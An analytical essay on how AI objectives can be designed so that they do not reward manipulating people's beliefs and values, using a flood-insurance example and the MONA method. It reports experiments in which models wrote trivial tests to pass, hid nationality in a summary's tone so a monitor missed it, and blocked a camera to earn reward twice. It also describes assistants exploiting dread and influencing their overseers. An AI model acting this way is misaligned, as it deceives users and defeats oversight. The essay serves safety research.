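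Suppose that half of all customers face a risk of 0.2 and the rest a risk of 0.1, but everyone believes the risk is 0.1. An assistant trained with values blocked sells to everybody, honestly warning the first half and scaring the others. By their old values, customers lose 0.1 units each on average, since 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. An assistant with no reward for sales leaves them at 0. Selling only to those at higher risk would gain customers 0.1 on average. Blocking values alone is therefore better than blocking everything only if more than two thirds of customers face the higher risk.

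A designer could improve on this by checking every factual claim. With false scares ruled out and values correctly blocked, the assistant sells only to customers at higher risk, and the average gain is 0.1. But if the designer has misclassified dread as a belief, the assistant can switch to stories about ruined families, which contain no false claims. It again sells to everyone, and the average falls to −0.1. The misclassification lowers the average gain by 0.2 units per customer. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this loss, because customers who now dread floods value the policy at +0.2.

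Scoring sales with old values and accurate beliefs gives the most attractive results in the table, and is similar to an option that Carroll and colleagues mention. The designer would need to know the true risk for each home and how much the customer valued money before the message. Anyone who knew both could work out directly who should buy the policy.

If the objective under this rule always fills in the accurate belief, an assistant that says nothing to a higher-risk customer also scores 1, because the imagined customer already knows about the river. Counting only real sales restores the assistant's reason to warn customers. But an appeal to dread that leads to a sale at these homes then also scores 1, because the customer would have bought the policy if they had known the facts, and the score doesn't depend on how the assistant made the sale.

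### Protecting everything at once

A designer who cannot separate values from beliefs might treat the person's whole mind as delicate. Separating them is then unnecessary, and the assistant cannot gain by exploiting a mistake in the separation. In the flood example, this choice produces the row of zeros.

Taken literally, though, this objective gives almost no reward to an assistant that works by talking. It is calculated with the customer's mind as it would have been without the message, so the customer has not even learned that the policy exists. To reward any sale, the designer has to exempt some mental changes, such as noticing an offer or understanding an answer, and then decide whether to exempt understanding a flood warning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also requires deciding what belongs to a person's cognitive state and what belongs to the outside world.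 For example, a calendar reminder partly replaces memory, but it is on the person's phone.

Carey and Everitt criticize objectives that block the path through a person's instructions, because an assistant that gains nothing by influencing people also has no reason to inform them. If a customer asks about floods and the assistant is rewarded slightly more for short replies, it will choose a short false answer over a longer true one. Whether this does any damage again depends on stability.

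Another option is to score all the agent's later actions with a frozen model of the person's present preferences, as Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommenders. A model learned from ratings contains whatever mixture of beliefs and values produced them, so the designer need not separate the two. But the agent will continue to be scored by that mixture. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that scores itself by Charlie's initial judgement will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

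Retraining the model periodically may not help. In the earlier story about Bob, a model frozen after he had become a conspiracy theorist would reward the AI for keeping him one. If he recovered by chance, it would reward the AI for drawing him back in. If he were asked again while still influenced, he would say that he wanted more of the same.

Freezing the scoring model can even reward an AI for changing what a person wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an AI makes him anxious about dehydration, he aims for three units and drinks two. His reward then rises from −1 to 0 under his original preferences, but it is −5 under his new ones because he is anxious and still falls short.

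The full path-specific objective closes this loophole because it also holds Charlie's target at two when predicting how much he drinks. The predicted amount stays at one unit, so the AI gains nothing by worrying him. But to make this prediction, the designer needs a graph with an arrow from Charlie's target to his behaviour, and a rule for how strongly the target affects it. A designer can use a frozen scoring model without the graph only where the person's changed preferences cannot affect the things it scores. This condition holds for a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks on the posts it selects, but not for an assistant whose success depends on what people do afterwards.

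A designer who penalises every change in the person doesn't have to decide which changes are bad, but does have to measure their size. If the measure is how far the customer's betting terms moved, all three flood messages incur the same penalty, because each changed those terms by a factor of 2.25. To penalise the appeal to dread more than the honest warning, the designer must weigh a rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.2 against a doubling of what money is worth in a flood, which again requires separating beliefs from values.

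Carroll and colleagues consider a strict rule that needs no weights. An AI may serve a person's current wishes only if the person's preferences still develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. In most of their examples, the rule allows only inaction.

### Planning for the worst graph

A designer could avoid choosing one graph by listing all the graphs that fit the data and giving each action the lowest score it receives under any of them. Unlike guessing, this prevents the agent from benefiting from an action that one graph wrongly scores highly, if another graph on the list gives that action a low score.

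An example from Carey and Everitt shows when a worst-case rule works well. A person wants one of three things, and an AI must pick the matching action after hearing the person's request. The AI can also manipulate the person. Two models of the person differ only in how manipulation affects the request. An AI that is confident enough in one model will manipulate the person and then correct for the distortion it expects. If its model is right, the person's average utility is more than 2/3, but if the other model is right, it is −2/3. Leaving the person alone and doing what they ask gives 2/3 under both models. An AI that follows a worst-case rule therefore leaves the person alone and gives up a small possible gain.

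The flood policy has no such safe way to make a sale. Several explanations fit the customer's new bets, and under some of them the message changed values enough to account for the sale. The worst-case score is therefore 0, even if the message was an honest warning. The rule thus has the same effect as blocking beliefs and values together.

The designer can recover the reward by shortening the list of explanations. The warning gets its reward of 1 if, under every remaining explanation, the relative worth of money in a flood rises by less than the 25% limit worked out earlier. The designer then has to judge only how much of the change could have been a change in values, which is easier than judging exactly how much was, and an error within the limit does no harm. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the true explanation is missing from the list.

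Carroll and colleagues study a related rule that considers different reward functions instead of different graphs. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. In their example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

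When a person's possible selves disagree more sharply, the same rule allows only inaction. The agent would not influence Bob, but it would not get Diana off her couch either. Each reward function added to the list lets another possible self veto an action. Similarly, adding graphs to a list can lower an action's worst-case score but never raise it, so a designer who adds them for safety moves the agent closer to inaction. The designer must also define inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard in practice. For a social network, it could mean a chronological feed, a random one or no feed at all.

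### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

A designer may not need a graph of the person's mind to stop an agent from manipulating people for later gain. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's opinion of how useful that action will be. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions. If an assistant makes customers anxious for a month before offering them an insurance policy, the eventual sales do not count as a reward for making them anxious. The designer needs to know only which rewards come after which actions, and an engineer can read that from the system's records.

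*MONA* reports three experiments, including one in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. When trained with MONA, the same model earned less reward but wrote better code.

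In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same teacher's finances more doubtfully if she was English than if she was Welsh, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's score fell sharply. The score of the model trained with MONA did not, which shows that the MONA model was not using nationality.

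In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could earn the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as the designers intended.

These results show that removing credit for later rewards can prevent multi-step schemes, even ones the overseer cannot detect. But none of the experiments involved changing a person's beliefs or values, and the language-model tasks had just two steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

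MONA does not prevent manipulation that earns its reward within a single step. *MONA* gives the example of flattery, since a chatbot can win approval with one reply that tells users what they want to hear. A frightening message that immediately sells a flood policy is another example. The designer can remove the sale from the immediate reward and rely on the overseer's approval, but the overseer then has to judge the three messages. With data on the river, they can tell the honest warning from the false scare. For the appeal to dread, they must decide whether a story about a ruined family helps customers understand a risk or changes what they care about, so the designer has left the overseer to separate belief from value.

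This may still be an improvement. An overseer can consider each message's wording, facts and likely audience, and can reject a story without stating a general theory of preferences. But the agent can also influence the overseer. *MONA* proves that the agent keeps an incentive to control the approval it receives, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If customers give the approval, the messages are meant to persuade the same people who judge them.

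Basing approval on results would make it depend less on the overseer's opinion, but it brings back the original problem. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether its loan decision was right. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. *MONA* warns that a prediction market could have a similar problem, because traders might foresee that a trick will succeed and bid up its score even though no one has approved of it. In the flood example, traders betting on customer satisfaction would favour the appeal to dread.

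Long-term results can also enter through the measure the agent maximises. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each choice looks short-sighted, but if engineers keep retraining the predictor on the system's own results and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders depart from these conditions in several ways. An overseer who uses customers' later purchases to learn which messages to approve could lengthen the agent's horizon in the same way.

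A short horizon is not always safer, either. Clickbait wins a click now but reduces trust in the platform later, so a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Short horizons also limit what an agent can achieve, because MONA rewards only plans whose value an overseer can see in advance. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and that they later recognised as brilliant. The 2025 paper describes the method as probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and intended for much more capable ones.

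Carey and Everitt would give the final say to the person the system is dealing with. The system must shut down when asked, must ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, and must keep shutdown from doing harm. They prove that a system that meets all three conditions benefits the person on average. But the second and third conditions refer to the person's true utility, and they point out that a designer who knew it could have the system maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person. Their definition also allows a system to alter someone's mood or preferences if it does enough good at the same time, so the designer still has to decide whether to measure that good by the person's old values or their new ones.
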